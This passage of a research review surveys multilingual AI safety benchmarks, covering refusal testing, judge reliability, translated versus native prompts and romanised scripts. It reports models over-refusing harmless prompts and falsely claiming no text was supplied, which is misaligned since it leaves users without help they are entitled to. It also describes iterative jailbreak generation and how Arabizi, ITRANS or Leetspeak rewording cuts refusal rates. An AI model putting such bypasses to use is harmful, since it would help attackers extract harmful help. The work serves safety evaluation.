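A model that declined every request in Punjabi would have an unsafe rate of zero but be useless to Punjabi speakers. Detecting this requires harmless prompts in the same language. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, a small Mistral model refused 61.6% of the harmless Punjabi prompts. If it also refused about 62% of the harmful ones, its refusals would show no ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

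In *IndicJR*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) give the most detailed account of what such refusals look like. They tested 12 models in 12 South Asian languages and graded the responses using fixed rules and lists of refusal phrases for each language instead of an LLM judge. One version of the test required models to answer in a structured format and declare whether they would comply, refuse or abstain, while the other let them reply freely.

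Models refused far more harmless prompts when they had to use the structured format. In that format, they refused between 50% and 56% on average, depending on the language. GPT-4o refused 65% and Grok 4 about 4%. When models could reply freely, nine of the twelve refused none, and the highest rate was 17%. The free-reply test had only ten harmless prompts per language, so it could easily miss occasional refusals. Still, the results suggest that most of the over-refusal came from the format. The benchmark also has no English prompts, so it does not show that models over-refuse more in these languages than in English.

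Pattnayak and Chowdhuri also read 100 replies to harmless tasks wrapped in jailbreak-style instructions. The refusals were short, boilerplate apologies, and some were in English although the prompt was in an Indic language. Others wrongly claimed that the user had supplied no text, such as a Gujarati reply that apologised and said there was nothing to work on. The wrapping may have made some tasks look suspicious, but a model that says the text is missing has failed to process the prompt. If it gave the same reply to a harmful request, a grader looking for apologies could count it as a proper refusal.

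Over-refusal is not always worse outside English. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili. Many of the refused prompts mentioned race or ethnicity, which suggests that certain English words triggered the refusals. Gemini refused none in either language. The joint test also found differences in both directions. One model often refused harmless questions about intellectual property in Farsi, and responses were not consistently stricter in either Malay or English.

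*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) measured refusals of harmful and harmless prompts separately. Models refused harmful prompts less often in low-resource languages, and they refused an average of 9.8% of the harmless ones. Reporting both rates lets readers tell a model that recognises harm from one that is merely cautious or confused.

### Better grading

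The institutes' own results have considerable limits. They come from one run per language, although repeated runs in English and Japanese gave similar results. A single person annotated the Farsi and Telugu replies, and nobody independently checked the annotations. Both models date from 2024, so their acceptability rates are weak evidence about the frontier models of late 2026. The institutes also put system instructions and user messages in one block of text, which made it less clear which instructions the models should prioritize.

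Vij and colleagues recommend that future tests adapt prompts to the local culture, repeat runs, and try several LLM judges and grading instructions in different languages. They want judges to flag borderline replies for human review and propose separate labels for garbled, off-topic and mixed-language replies. They also suggest that annotators work without seeing the model's name or the judge's label. The Farsi annotator called for guidelines on what counts as a refusal in each language. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to validate LLM judges separately in each language and to publish how often graders disagree.

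Newer judges may do better when they only have to recognise a refusal. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) used Gemma 4 31B as its judge and had native speakers check its labels in five Indic languages. Agreement was almost perfect in four of them but lower in Telugu. In all 68 Telugu disagreements, the judge labelled the response a refusal and the native speaker labelled it compliance. Four prompts accounted for 46 of the 68. The reviewers could see the judge's labels here too, so the test may overstate the judge's accuracy.

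Judges that grade refusals reliably in some languages may be less reliable in others. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), a study of misinformation, three older judges usually matched human labels of compliance and refusal more than 85% of the time. Their agreement was notably lower and more variable in Igbo, a language of Nigeria.

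## Do translated prompts resemble what people ask in their own language?

Even with an accurate translation and a reliable judge, a test can use prompts that nobody would send. Most multilingual refusal benchmarks start from requests written in English to test a model. A translated request may differ from what people write in their own language in the harms it asks about, the institutions and names it mentions, and its wording.

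### Harms, local references and wording

Some harms depend on institutions that exist only in certain places. Many tenants in South Korea give their landlord a large lump-sum deposit, called *jeonse*, instead of paying monthly rent, and fraudsters have found ways to steal these deposits. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) include jeonse fraud as a category in their benchmark, *XL-SafetyBench*, and argue that nobody could discover it by translating generic English prompts. Even if a model refused every translated request about phishing or stolen credit cards, the test would not show how it handles jeonse fraud.

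IndoSafety, an Indonesian benchmark, has seven categories of its own, including regional separatism, supernatural beliefs and misinterpretation of Pancasila, the country's official philosophy. Local lists like this one can include debatable harms. A model should clearly refuse to help steal a deposit, but people may reasonably disagree about whether it should refuse to give an unorthodox reading of a state philosophy.

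Other harms exist everywhere but involve institutions and names that differ from country to country. CultureGuard, a safety dataset, replaces American Social Security numbers with India's Aadhaar identity numbers, which makes requests about identity theft more realistic in India. Slurs are harder to translate because a literal translation may not be an insult, and a slur aimed at a local community may have no English equivalent.

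Translated prompts can be worded differently from what people would write themselves, even when the harm and the setting are the same. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), native speakers found some MultiJail translations less threatening even though they were accurate. In IndoSafety, models that seemed safe on formal Indonesian gave unsafe replies much more often to colloquial Indonesian. Romanised and mixed writing differ even more from the standard language used in most translations. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026), native speakers who held their own conversations with models got harmful replies more often than machine-translated prompts did, though they could also vary their tactics.

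### How three test sets were built

Aya Red-teaming, LinguaSafe and XL-SafetyBench all go beyond literal translation, but in different ways.

| | Aya Red-teaming | LinguaSafe | XL-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | 8 | 12 | 10, each paired with one country |
| Size | About 8,000 prompts | About 45,000 entries | 5,500 test cases |
| Source of the material | People wrote prompts in each language | English prompts, translated or localised, and native text from the web | Language models drafted prompts in each language and native speakers chose among them |
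| Comparisons it allows | Global and local harms | Languages and types of harm | Countries, and shared and country-specific harms |

Aya Red-teaming, from 2024, is the simplest of the three. It labels each prompt "global" if people anywhere would recognise the harm, or "local" if the harm belongs to a particular culture. Researchers can then compare a model's unsafe rates for the two kinds of harm within one language. This comparison avoids translation, but the local prompts may also be easier or harder to refuse for other reasons.

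*LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) combines native, translated and localised material. Most of the native material is text from online forums and social media, which two safety classifiers filtered for harmful content. These posts show how people express hostility or prejudice to each other, but they are not requests to a chat assistant. The classifiers may also have missed the unfamiliar local expressions that make native text valuable.

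For the localised prompts, Google Translate or a language model produced a first draft. A language model then listed the errors and scored how well the draft would work as a safety test in the target language. A model rewrote drafts that scored below a threshold, and human reviewers checked the results. Their instructions were to change names, addresses, currencies and idioms to local ones, but to keep the original nationality in a prompt about prejudice against that nationality.

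Ning and colleagues checked 500 prompts in Bengali and 500 in Malay. In Bengali, the error rate fell from 71% for a language model's plain translations to 12% after the full process. In Malay, it fell from 36% to 3%.

The instructions also allowed a localised prompt to be more harmful than the original, but never less. This protects the test from translations that turn a question about a crime into an innocent one. However, it may make the prompts more harmful on average outside English, so a difference in unsafe rates between languages could partly reflect the editing.

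LinguaSafe contains native, localised and translated prompts, but Ning and colleagues report results only by language and type of harm, so they don't show whether the three kinds of prompt produce different unsafe rates. Their case for native material relies on earlier research, which found that models produce less toxic output in response to translated text than to text originally written in the language.

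The results by language are mixed. Ning and colleagues gave each model a vulnerability score, where lower is safer, that combines its unsafe rate with its mistakes in a multiple-choice test of recognising harmful prompts. They write that most models did significantly better in English, but only four of the nine had their best score in English. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.0 in English, 5.9 in Thai and 28.3 in Hungarian. Thai and Hungarian are both medium-resource languages, so resource level does not explain the difference in their scores.

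XL-SafetyBench starts with harms in each country. Of its 5,500 cases, 4,500 test refusal and 1,000 test whether models detect cultural taboos. The refusal cases cover 50 subcategories of harm per country, half shared by all the countries and half specific to that country. To find the country-specific ones, a language model searched the web for local laws, scandals and social problems, a second model checked its suggestions, and two native speakers ranked the best candidates.

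Language models also drafted the requests, and the native speakers chose three for each subcategory. The requests about shared harms mention local details too, such as the banks and messaging apps people in the country use. Choi and colleagues consider the prompts native because models wrote them directly in each language, but they are native only in a loose sense, since speakers of the language selected them and did not write them.

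### Do local references make models less safe?

Neuwinger and colleagues ran the closest test of localisation. They filled the blanks in their translated requests with general terms in one version and local references in the other. The local references came from a "cultural card" that a language model wrote for each language, listing groups, organisations, events and institutions. Both versions kept the same underlying request, and the same judge labelled the replies.

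The table shows average unsafe rates outside English for all eight models.

| Model | HarmBench, translated | HarmBench, localised | WildGuardMix, translated | WildGuardMix, localised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 4.2% | 2.5% | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 13.7% | 11.9% | 10.7% | 10.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.3% | 2.6% | 5.6% | 4.5% |
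| Apertus-8B | 10.1% | 12.2% | 10.5% | 8.7% |
| Apertus-70B | 13.0% | 6.0% | 14.2% | 9.3% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 1.9% | 1.8% | 2.8% | 2.4% |

In 14 of the 16 comparisons, the localised prompts had a lower unsafe rate than the translated ones. For Apertus-70B on HarmBench, the rate fell by more than half. Local references therefore did not generally make these models less safe.

Neuwinger and colleagues nevertheless emphasise that localised prompts expose failures that translation misses. This can be true even if localised prompts produce fewer unsafe answers overall. Suppose that a model answers 10 of 100 translated requests harmfully and only 6 of their localised versions, but that it refused 3 of those 6 in translation. The localised set has the lower unsafe rate and still reveals three failures that the translated set missed.

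The two averages being compared may also cover different mixes of requests, because the researchers localised a request only where a local reference fitted. As a result, 9,463 of the more than 216,000 prompts in the HarmBench set are localised. Naming a real extremist group or a notorious crime might itself make the harmful aim easier to recognise, though the study did not test this.

Safety experts who were native or fluent speakers gave the prompts 4.46 out of 5 for cultural fit, but they rated prompts in only 11 of the 60 languages. The study took every request from an English set and changed only the references, so its results don't cover harms missing from that set, such as jeonse fraud. The evidence Gaikwad cites on localised African-language prompts concerns safety classifiers, not refusals by chat models.

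Benchmarks built around local values can produce high unsafe rates. In FLAMES, a Chinese benchmark that includes values such as harmony and benevolence, ChatGPT's unsafe rate was 53%, compared with 1.6% and 3.1% on two other Chinese benchmarks. But the other two also used simpler prompts, so the difference does not show how much the cultural content mattered.

### Unsafe rates in ten countries

Choi and colleagues tested ten frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on XL-SafetyBench. Both now have newer successors. The table shows unsafe rates for four of the ten models tested and the average for all ten.

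| Country and language | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | Grok 4.20 | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, Arabic | 63.8% | 78.4% | 21.1% | 26.2% | 57.0% |
| South Korea, Korean | 45.3% | 61.8% | 7.1% | 38.9% | 52.8% |
| Spain, Spanish | 50.2% | 45.8% | 4.2% | 48.2% | 48.3% |
| Japan, Japanese | 58.0% | 38.9% | 6.0% | 21.1% | 47.9% |
| Germany, German | 36.2% | 43.3% | 4.9% | 37.8% | 43.9% |
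| France, French | 52.9% | 34.7% | 3.3% | 34.4% | 43.6% |
| India, Hindi | 48.7% | 36.7% | 1.8% | 35.8% | 42.2% |
| Türkiye, Turkish | 33.8% | 30.9% | 3.8% | 31.3% | 39.1% |
| Indonesia, Indonesian | 42.0% | 33.3% | 2.9% | 29.1% | 38.7% |
| United States, English | 40.4% | 30.4% | 4.0% | 3.1% | 34.5% |

The United States had the lowest average unsafe rate and the UAE the highest, but the order differed between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was 78% for the UAE and 30% for the United States, while GPT-5.4's rate was lower for Türkiye (34%) than for the United States (40%). The GPT-5.4 difference could be due to chance. Its margin of error would be about 6.3 percentage points if the 450 prompts per country were independent, but it is wider because those prompts are disguised versions of only 150 requests.

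Grok accounts for much of the apparent advantage of English. Its unsafe rate was 3.1% for the United States and at least 21% for every other country. Without Grok, the average unsafe rate for the United States rises to 38.0%, less than two percentage points below Türkiye and Indonesia. The UAE and South Korea remain well above it.

These rates are much higher than those for plain harmful requests because every prompt in this part of the benchmark is a jailbreak. For each of the 150 requests per country, an attacking model wrote disguised versions and tried them on GPT-4.1, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A judge reported which attempts worked, and the attacking model used this feedback to refine later ones. The final set contains one successful attack on each of the three models for every request.

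Choosing prompts in this way can create differences between countries, because the attacking models may write more persuasive disguises in some languages than in others. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the selection may also affect models differently. All three models used to select the attacks came from OpenAI or Google, so the surviving prompts may suit newer GPT and Gemini models better than Claude or Grok.

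The requests also differ. The Korean prompts included fraud involving jeonse rental deposits, the French prompts included a local form of drug smuggling, and even prompts about the same harms involved different companies and laws. Because the study paired each country with only one language, the researchers cannot separate the effect of Arabic, for example, from that of the UAE's prompts. They propose testing countries that share a language, such as Spain, Mexico and Argentina.

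General ability in the language does not explain the rates either. On 500 questions from Global-MMLU, a multilingual knowledge test, the ten models averaged 84.7% accuracy in Arabic and 84.5% in Turkish, but their average unsafe rates were 57.0% for the UAE and 39.1% for Türkiye. Across all pairs of model and language, higher accuracy went with lower unsafe rates (r = −0.47), but the correlation almost disappeared (r = −0.03) once the researchers removed the average differences between models and between languages.

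A prompt's language can also affect responses to jailbreaks and plain requests differently. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, two small models refused translated jailbreaks more often in several languages than in English. In Bengali, their refusal rates were 28 and 41 percentage points higher. When the models did not refuse, their answers were also less harmful than in English, which suggests they had trouble following long role-play instructions. The paper recommends reporting jailbreaks and plain requests separately, so the XL-SafetyBench rates should not be read as rates for people who ask openly.

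The comparison of shared and country-specific harms avoids some of these problems, because both groups of prompts are in the same language and went through the same process. The average unsafe rate was 44.2% for shared harms and 45.3% for country-specific ones. Grok had the largest difference, at 4.3 percentage points, and two models had slightly lower unsafe rates on the country-specific harms.

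Choi and colleagues think the 1.1-point gap understates the effect of local content because the shared prompts contain local details too. The selection of attacks may also have narrowed the gap. If country-specific requests were easier to disguise, the attacker would have needed fewer attempts on them, but the final set would still contain one successful attack per target in both groups. The small gap is therefore weak evidence that local harms make no difference, although it doesn't support the idea that they make a large one.

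Only the cultural part of XL-SafetyBench gave models the same content in two languages. It tests whether a model notices a taboo hidden in an ordinary task, such as a plan that involves throwing away bread in Türkiye. Across seven countries, models noticed 47.5% of the taboos in the local language and the same share in English. They did up to 6.3 points better in the local language for the three European countries, and up to 4.2 points better in English for Türkiye, South Korea, India and Japan. Testing the jailbreak prompts in both languages too would help separate the effect of language from the effect of each country's prompts.

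The labels add further uncertainty. A reply counted as unsafe even if it gave only partial or indirect guidance, and the LLM judge agreed with native speakers on 82.9% of 700 replies from seven countries.

### Low unsafe rates in models made for one language

Choi and colleagues also tested 27 models developed for particular countries, such as CroissantLLM for French and Sarvam for Indian languages. Some had low unsafe rates, but many of those often gave irrelevant or incoherent replies. Across the 27 models, those with lower unsafe rates tended to have higher rates of non-engagement (a correlation of −0.81).

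This correlation is partly arithmetic, because every reply is either unsafe, a refusal or non-engagement, and a model with more of one must have less of the others. The breakdown for individual models is clearer evidence. Seven of the 27 models had unsafe rates below 35%, and in four of those seven, non-engagement was more common than refusal.

| Model | Unsafe | Non-engagement | Refused | Unsafe share of replies that engaged or refused |
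|---|---|---|---|---|
| CroissantLLM (French) | 8.0% | 62.9% | 29.1% | 22% |
| Teuken-7B (German) | 17.6% | 54.4% | 28.0% | 39% |
| Param2-17B (Hindi) | 24.2% | 72.7% | 3.1% | 89% |
| Sarvam-105B (Hindi) | 34.7% | 1.6% | 63.7% | 35% |

Param2-17B had a lower unsafe rate than Sarvam-105B, but it refused only 3.1% of the prompts, and about nine in ten of its relevant, coherent replies were harmful. Sarvam-105B almost always understood the prompts and refused nearly two-thirds of them. Evaluations that use realistic prompts in the local language therefore still need to report refusal and non-engagement separately.

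CroissantLLM's figures are less certain than the others. The researchers had to exclude 100 of its 450 replies, mostly because the prompts were too long for the model.

### How far benchmarks rely on translation

Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, reviewed 37 benchmarks, 27 on safety and the rest on general ability. They classified eight as fully native, two as fully translated, two as synthetic and 25 as mixtures. They still call translation from English the dominant method because many of the mixtures are mostly translations. In PolyGuard, for example, 77% of the 1.91 million items are machine translations.

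The "mixture" label is too broad to be precise. Mustafa and Wu scored each benchmark's use of native data 0 if the data was mostly translated, 1 if it was a mixture and 2 if it was mostly native. They gave MultiJail a 1, although all its non-English prompts are translations. When they independently scored a sample of benchmarks, their agreement on this score was only slightly better than chance (κ = 0.21). They later sharpened the definition and rescored the benchmarks, but the individual scores remain rough.

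The authors agreed much more closely on local categories of harm (κ = 0.71). By their scores, 12 of the 27 safety benchmarks use a Western list of harms unchanged, eight adapt such a list and seven derive their categories locally. Only seven of the safety benchmarks focus on low-resource languages, compared with nine of the ten general ones. Researchers can evidently collect native data in these languages, but they have done so less often for safety benchmarks.

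One reason to translate prompts is that having native speakers write them takes money and labour. AfriHate, a dataset of hate speech in 15 African languages, needed more than 20 institutions. RTP-LX, which covers 28 languages, paid professional localisers between $19 and $54 an hour. Recruiting native speakers can also skew the sample. AraSafe collected 12,000 prompts from 110 Arabic speakers in eight countries, but about two-thirds of the contributors came from Egypt.

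Translation can also remove material from a test. ChatGPT refused to translate some of the unsafe content in SafetyBench, a benchmark in Chinese and English, and altered some of the rest, so SafetyBench used another translation service. It also dropped the category of sensitive topics because the appropriate answers to political questions differed between the two languages.

Mustafa and Wu conclude that native benchmarks consistently reveal weaknesses that translated ones miss, but their evidence is weaker than the wording suggests. They cite LinguaSafe, which did not compare native and translated prompts, and IndoSafety, where models did worse on colloquial and regional language than on formal Indonesian. IndoSafety supports the narrower conclusion that a test in formal language can overstate safety.

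### Translated tests of general knowledge

Tests of knowledge and reasoning offer better evidence about translation because researchers have compared translated and native tests on the same models. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ranked 30 models by their test scores and correlated the rankings with those from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two replies. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings had the same order, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated.

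For Chinese, the correlation was 0.68 for CMMLU, which uses questions from real Chinese exams. It was 0.47 for a machine translation of MMLU, an English test of knowledge across many subjects, and 0.49 for a human translation. Human translation therefore raised the correlation only slightly, which suggests that the content of the questions mattered more than their wording.

The comparison covers only Chinese, and not every translated test did worse than the native one. Scores on machine-translated science questions correlated at 0.82 with the Chinese votes, and scores on a mathematics test correlated at 0.86. A translated test can therefore be a good guide when its subject is much the same everywhere. The votes also measure which replies people prefer, not which are safe.

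Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, found a similar pattern in October 2026. They compared translated MMLU with native tests in five Nordic and Baltic languages, using 29 models. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which counts the pairs of models that two tests put in the same order (C) and in opposite orders (D). Leaving ties aside:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

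The rankings of 29 models on translated MMLU closely matched their rankings on a set of Swedish university entrance and professional exams (τ = 0.89), with roughly 22 of the 406 pairs of models in opposite orders. The match with SwedishFacts, a test about Swedish people and events, was much weaker (τ = 0.51), with roughly 99 pairs in opposite orders. Both comparisons used the same Swedish translation of MMLU, so the quality of that translation cannot explain the difference.

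Local content is one likely cause, but the question format may also have lowered agreement, since SwedishFacts was the only test with open-ended questions. Agreement was still 0.82 for a Danish citizenship test, even though about 95% of its questions require local knowledge.

High agreement may only mean that strong models do well on every test. Thellmann and colleagues therefore checked whether the translated score helped predict the native score after accounting for a model's size and its reading ability in the language. For the Swedish exams, the translated score explained a further 12.8% of the variation between models. For SwedishFacts, it added nothing statistically significant (p = 0.24).

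Refusal benchmarks may follow the same pattern, though no study has yet shown this. If they do, translated prompts would be a reasonable stand-in for harms such as bomb-making, which differ little between countries, but a poor one for jeonse fraud. A ranking of models also doesn't show how often each one gives unsafe replies, since two tests can produce the same ranking even if one elicits twice as many harmful replies.

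### Comparability and realism

Translated prompts have a major advantage over native ones because every language gets the same requests. If a model refuses a request in English but answers an accurate translation of it in Thai, the content of the request cannot explain the difference, as it could if the prompts had been written separately in each language.

Suppose a model handles harmful requests equally well in two languages, giving harmful answers to 5% of blunt requests and 30% of vague ones in each. But the native prompts in the second language are vaguer.

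| Test set | Blunt requests | Vague requests | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80 | 20 | 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10% |
| Native prompts in the other language | 40 | 60 | 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 30% = 20% |

The gap of 10 percentage points comes entirely from the prompts, so it doesn't show that the model refuses less reliably in the second language. But if speakers of that language really do write more vaguely, 20% is the right estimate of how often the model fails them. A translated set would show no gap between the languages, but it would also put the second language's unsafe rate at 10%, half of what its speakers experience.

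Translation may also distort scores less than critics assume. In *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, Lin, Liu and Li (2026) examined whether English phrasing left over in Chinese translations affects scores on knowledge tests. When they translated the Chinese questions back into English, accuracy differed from that on the original English by an average of about two percentage points, and the margin of error nearly included zero difference.

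They also had a language model rewrite translated Chinese questions to sound more natural without changing their content. Accuracy rose by about ten points on the questions with the most traces of English and hardly changed on the rest. Translation therefore affected some questions more than others, and no single correction would remove the effect. Awkward phrasing does not change the right answer to these multiple-choice questions, but in a refusal test, a change of tone may alter whether the request sounds harmful.

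A benchmark can include both translated and native prompts if it reports them separately. Translated prompts would measure whether refusal carries over between languages, and native prompts would measure how often a model fails on requests that speakers of a language might make. Mustafa and Wu recommend a minimum share of native prompts in every language and a clear account of where each part of a dataset came from. Translating the native prompts into English would show whether a high rate of unsafe responses comes from the language or from the requests.

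### What people actually ask

There is some evidence from chat logs that people ask for similar things in different languages. Wu and colleagues had a language model sort 10,000 messages by task in each of six languages: English, Chinese, French, German, Spanish and Russian. The messages came from Chatbot Arena and WildChat, another collection of conversations with chat assistants. Writing was the most common task in all six languages, at 30% to 45% of messages, and programming and common-sense questions were usually among the top three. The largest difference they highlight is in programming, which made up 17% of Russian messages and 6% of German ones.

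The categories are too broad to show whether the requests are alike. A letter to a landlord in Seoul and one to a landlord in Chicago would both count as writing, though only the first might mention a jeonse deposit. All six languages are high-resource, and people who use research websites may not be typical. The study did not look at harmful requests.

Published research includes few logs of real harmful requests broken down by language. None of the three test sets uses such logs. Their material comes from commissioned writers, English datasets, web forums and language models. OpenAI bases its results for GPT-6 Astra partly on real use but does not separate them by language. No one outside the companies can therefore check how closely the harmful requests in any of these benchmarks resemble those people send in Korean, Bengali or Swahili.

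Companies that run chat services could compare a sample of harmful requests that users write in their own languages with the benchmark prompts, and publish the differences but not the messages. They would need native speakers to read unfiltered samples as well as flagged ones, because a classifier that works poorly in Bengali, for example, would find fewer harmful requests and would probably miss the indirect and colloquial ones that translated benchmarks also lack.

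## What happens when people use dialect, Latin letters or mixed languages?

Translated benchmarks normally use a language's standard written form, such as formal Arabic in Arabic script or formal Hindi in Devanagari. But people often write in dialect, spell words in Latin letters, or switch languages partway through a conversation. A high refusal rate in standard Hindi therefore doesn't guarantee the same rate when people type Hindi in these other ways.

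### How people type

Some of the clearest figures on romanised writing come from *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025), which sampled WhatsApp messages that mothers, pregnant women and carers had sent to a maternal health organisation in India.

| Language | Messages in the sample | Share in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 860 | 82% |
| Telugu | 523 | 73% |
| Punjabi | 356 | 64% |
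| Kannada | 463 | 45% |
| Nepali | 212 | 41% |
| Marathi | 418 | 39% |

The sample came from one organisation, and the researchers selected it to cover different languages and message lengths, so the shares may differ elsewhere. Mixing languages is also common in India. *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali* (2025) cites research that found the share of Indian Twitter users who preferred Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, rose from 44.9% in 2014 to 56.3% after 2020. Yet *The Invisible Gap* (Sharma, Meesala and colleagues, 2026) points out that most multilingual benchmarks test only formal text in the native script.

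Arabizi, Arabic written in Latin letters and numerals, spread because early phones did not properly support Arabic script. It may now be in decline. *Romanized Arabic Across Dialects* (Keleg, Ben Abdallah and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 189 Arabic speakers, most of them from Algeria, Egypt, Lebanon, Morocco and Tunisia. In these five countries, more respondents said their use of Arabizi had fallen since they began texting than said it had risen. Ten Egyptians had stopped using it, compared with at most one person in each of the other countries. Some respondents in Lebanon, Morocco and Tunisia still preferred it to Arabic script. The researchers recruited through social media and academic mailing lists, so these answers don't show how common Arabizi is in any country.

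Arabizi, which is Arabic written in Latin letters, has no standard spelling. Keleg and colleagues cite a collection of Algerian comments with 69 spellings of the phrase for "God willing". One spelling can also stand for several words. For example, *matar* can mean "airport" or "rain". A model may therefore need the rest of the sentence to identify a word that would be clear in Arabic script.

The main published counts from chat logs don't show how often people write to AI models in these ways. For *WILDCHAT*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected about a million conversations with ChatGPT and identified 68 languages, with English accounting for 53% of turns. Their software gave each turn a single language label, so a message mixing Hindi and English counted as one or the other. Two filters together flagged 10.5% of user turns as toxic, but the researchers don't report how many of those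 were romanised or mixed. The conversations are public, so others could count the romanised and mixed messages.

Mixing languages within a message may be less common in some communities than test designers assume. In *Beyond Bilingual* (Bush, Minnaar and colleagues, 2026), 42 students in Curaçao and Aruba talked to a chatbot. Many people on these islands use Dutch, English, Spanish and a local creole, Papiamentu or Papiamento. The students changed language between messages but rarely within one. They wrote mostly in English, though the share of messages in Spanish or the creole rose from 15% in a conversation about university life to 24% in one about local food and culture. A test for people who write this way would need conversations that change language between messages.

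### Refusal in Arabic script and in Arabizi

*Recoverable but Unused* (Bin Safi, November 2026) tested how ten open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters handled the same 200 harmful requests from AdvBench in six written forms: Arabic and Arabizi, Hindi in Devanagari and in a formal Latin-letter scheme called ITRANS, and English and Leetspeak, which replaces some letters with digits.

Llama-3.1-8B refused 91% of the requests in Arabic script but only 11.5% in Arabizi. All ten models refused less often in Arabizi, with drops ranging from 22.5 percentage points for Gemma-3-27B to 89 points for Qwen3-4B. An LLM judge sorted the replies into four groups, and the table gives the averages for the ten models.

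| Reply | Arabic script | Arabizi | Hindi, Devanagari | Hindi, ITRANS | English | Leetspeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 93.2% | 25.4% | 92.5% | 31.8% | 98.0% | 47.8% |
| On topic | 5.6% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 8.7% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| Off topic | 1.2% | 64.2% | 1.4% | 57.5% | 0.1% | 51.8% |
| Unusable | 0.1% | 5.5% | 0.2% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When the models stopped refusing, they mostly produced off-topic text instead. They addressed the request about as rarely in Arabizi as in Arabic script. Some of the on-topic replies were harmless, such as safety warnings about explosives. A second judge examined all 548 on-topic replies and found specific, usable harmful content in 116, or 1.0% of the 12,000 replies in the whole test.

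In Arabizi, 15 of 2,000 replies (0.75%) contained specific harmful content. Counting every reply that wasn't a refusal as unsafe would give a rate of 74.6%, about a hundred times higher. None of Llama-3.1-8B's 200 Arabizi replies contained such content, even though the model refused few of the requests. Harmful content was slightly rarer in the three rewritten forms combined (50 of 6,000 replies) than in the three standard ones (66 of 6,000).

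The replies had a limit of 96 tokens, which could have cut off harmful detail. But when Bin Safi allowed five models 256 tokens for a sample of the rewritten requests, only 11 of 750 replies (1.5%) contained specific harmful content.

More capable models may behave differently. Gemma-3-27B, the largest model tested, engaged with far more of the Arabizi requests than most of the others did. It refused 74% of them, but it also produced eight of the 15 harmful Arabizi replies. Frontier models that read Arabizi more fluently could refuse more, give more harmful help, or both, but Bin Safi did not test any.

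The Arabizi in this test may also differ from what people type. Bin Safi started from machine-translated Arabic, which is probably close to the formal standard, and had it romanised by hand. But speakers are generally thought to use Arabizi mainly for dialect.

### Can the models read the requests?

A model that replies off topic may be unable to read the request, or it may work out the meaning but fail to use it when replying. To separate these explanations, Bin Safi tested whether models could match a rewritten request to its meaning, choosing from four options in the original script. The wrong options were similar harmful requests, so recognising the general subject was not enough.

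Bin Safi compared the probabilities that the models assigned to the four answer letters instead of having them write replies, so a refusal could not affect the result. Small models often favour a particular letter, so each of the 50 requests appeared four times, with the correct answer in a different position each time. Guessing would score 25%. Models also had to match a request to an exact copy of itself more than 90% of the time. Six of the 18 combinations of model and script failed this check, and Bin Safi excluded them.

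The table shows the results for Arabizi, including a second version of the test with the options in English. "Engaged" means the model either refused the request or addressed it when asked to reply normally.

| Model | Picked the right meaning, Arabic options | Picked the right meaning, English options | Engaged in a normal reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 78.5% | 56.5% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.5% | 63.0% | 10% |
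| Qwen3-8B | 85.5% | 63.0% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.0% | 50.5% | 20% |

The three Qwen models could identify most of the requests but rarely engaged with them. Llama-3.1-8B did much worse than they did when the options were in Arabic, so poor reading probably explains more of the sharp drop in its refusal rate. The Qwen models scored lower when the options were in English, perhaps because they could no longer match the sound of an Arabizi word to its Arabic spelling.

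The models refused requests more often when they had identified the meaning, but they still did not refuse most of them. Across the valid combinations in all three rewritten forms, they refused 18% of the requests whose meaning they had identified and 8% of the rest.

The matching test is easier than reading a request unaided, because one of the options supplies the correct meaning. A model might recognise a few words and choose the closest option, even if it couldn't work out the request on its own. Bin Safi acknowledges that a correct choice doesn't prove the model uses the same information when it writes a reply. The results show that the Qwen models can read at least some Arabizi, but they may understand it only partly.

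Another experiment suggests that models' difficulty reading the text is still a large part of the problem. Five models first rewrote each request in its standard form, then answered the rewritten version. Refusal rates rose in 11 of 15 combinations of model and script. For Hindi in ITRANS, which has fixed spelling rules, Gemma-3-4B's refusal rate rose from 34% to 86%. For Arabizi, no model's rate rose by more than ten points, and two models refused slightly less often. The models made more mistakes when converting Arabizi, sometimes turning a harmful word into a harmless one.

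Khullar and colleagues found a similar difficulty with real messages, though they tested judgements of medical urgency, not refusal. Four leading models misclassified 25.2% of non-emergency romanised messages as containing too little information, compared with 12.8% of those in native script. Converting the romanised messages to native script raised GPT-4o's weighted F1 score from 75.9 to 80.1 and Qwen3-80B's from 70.5 to 78.0, close to or above their scores on messages originally in native script.

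### Why did IndicJR find the opposite?

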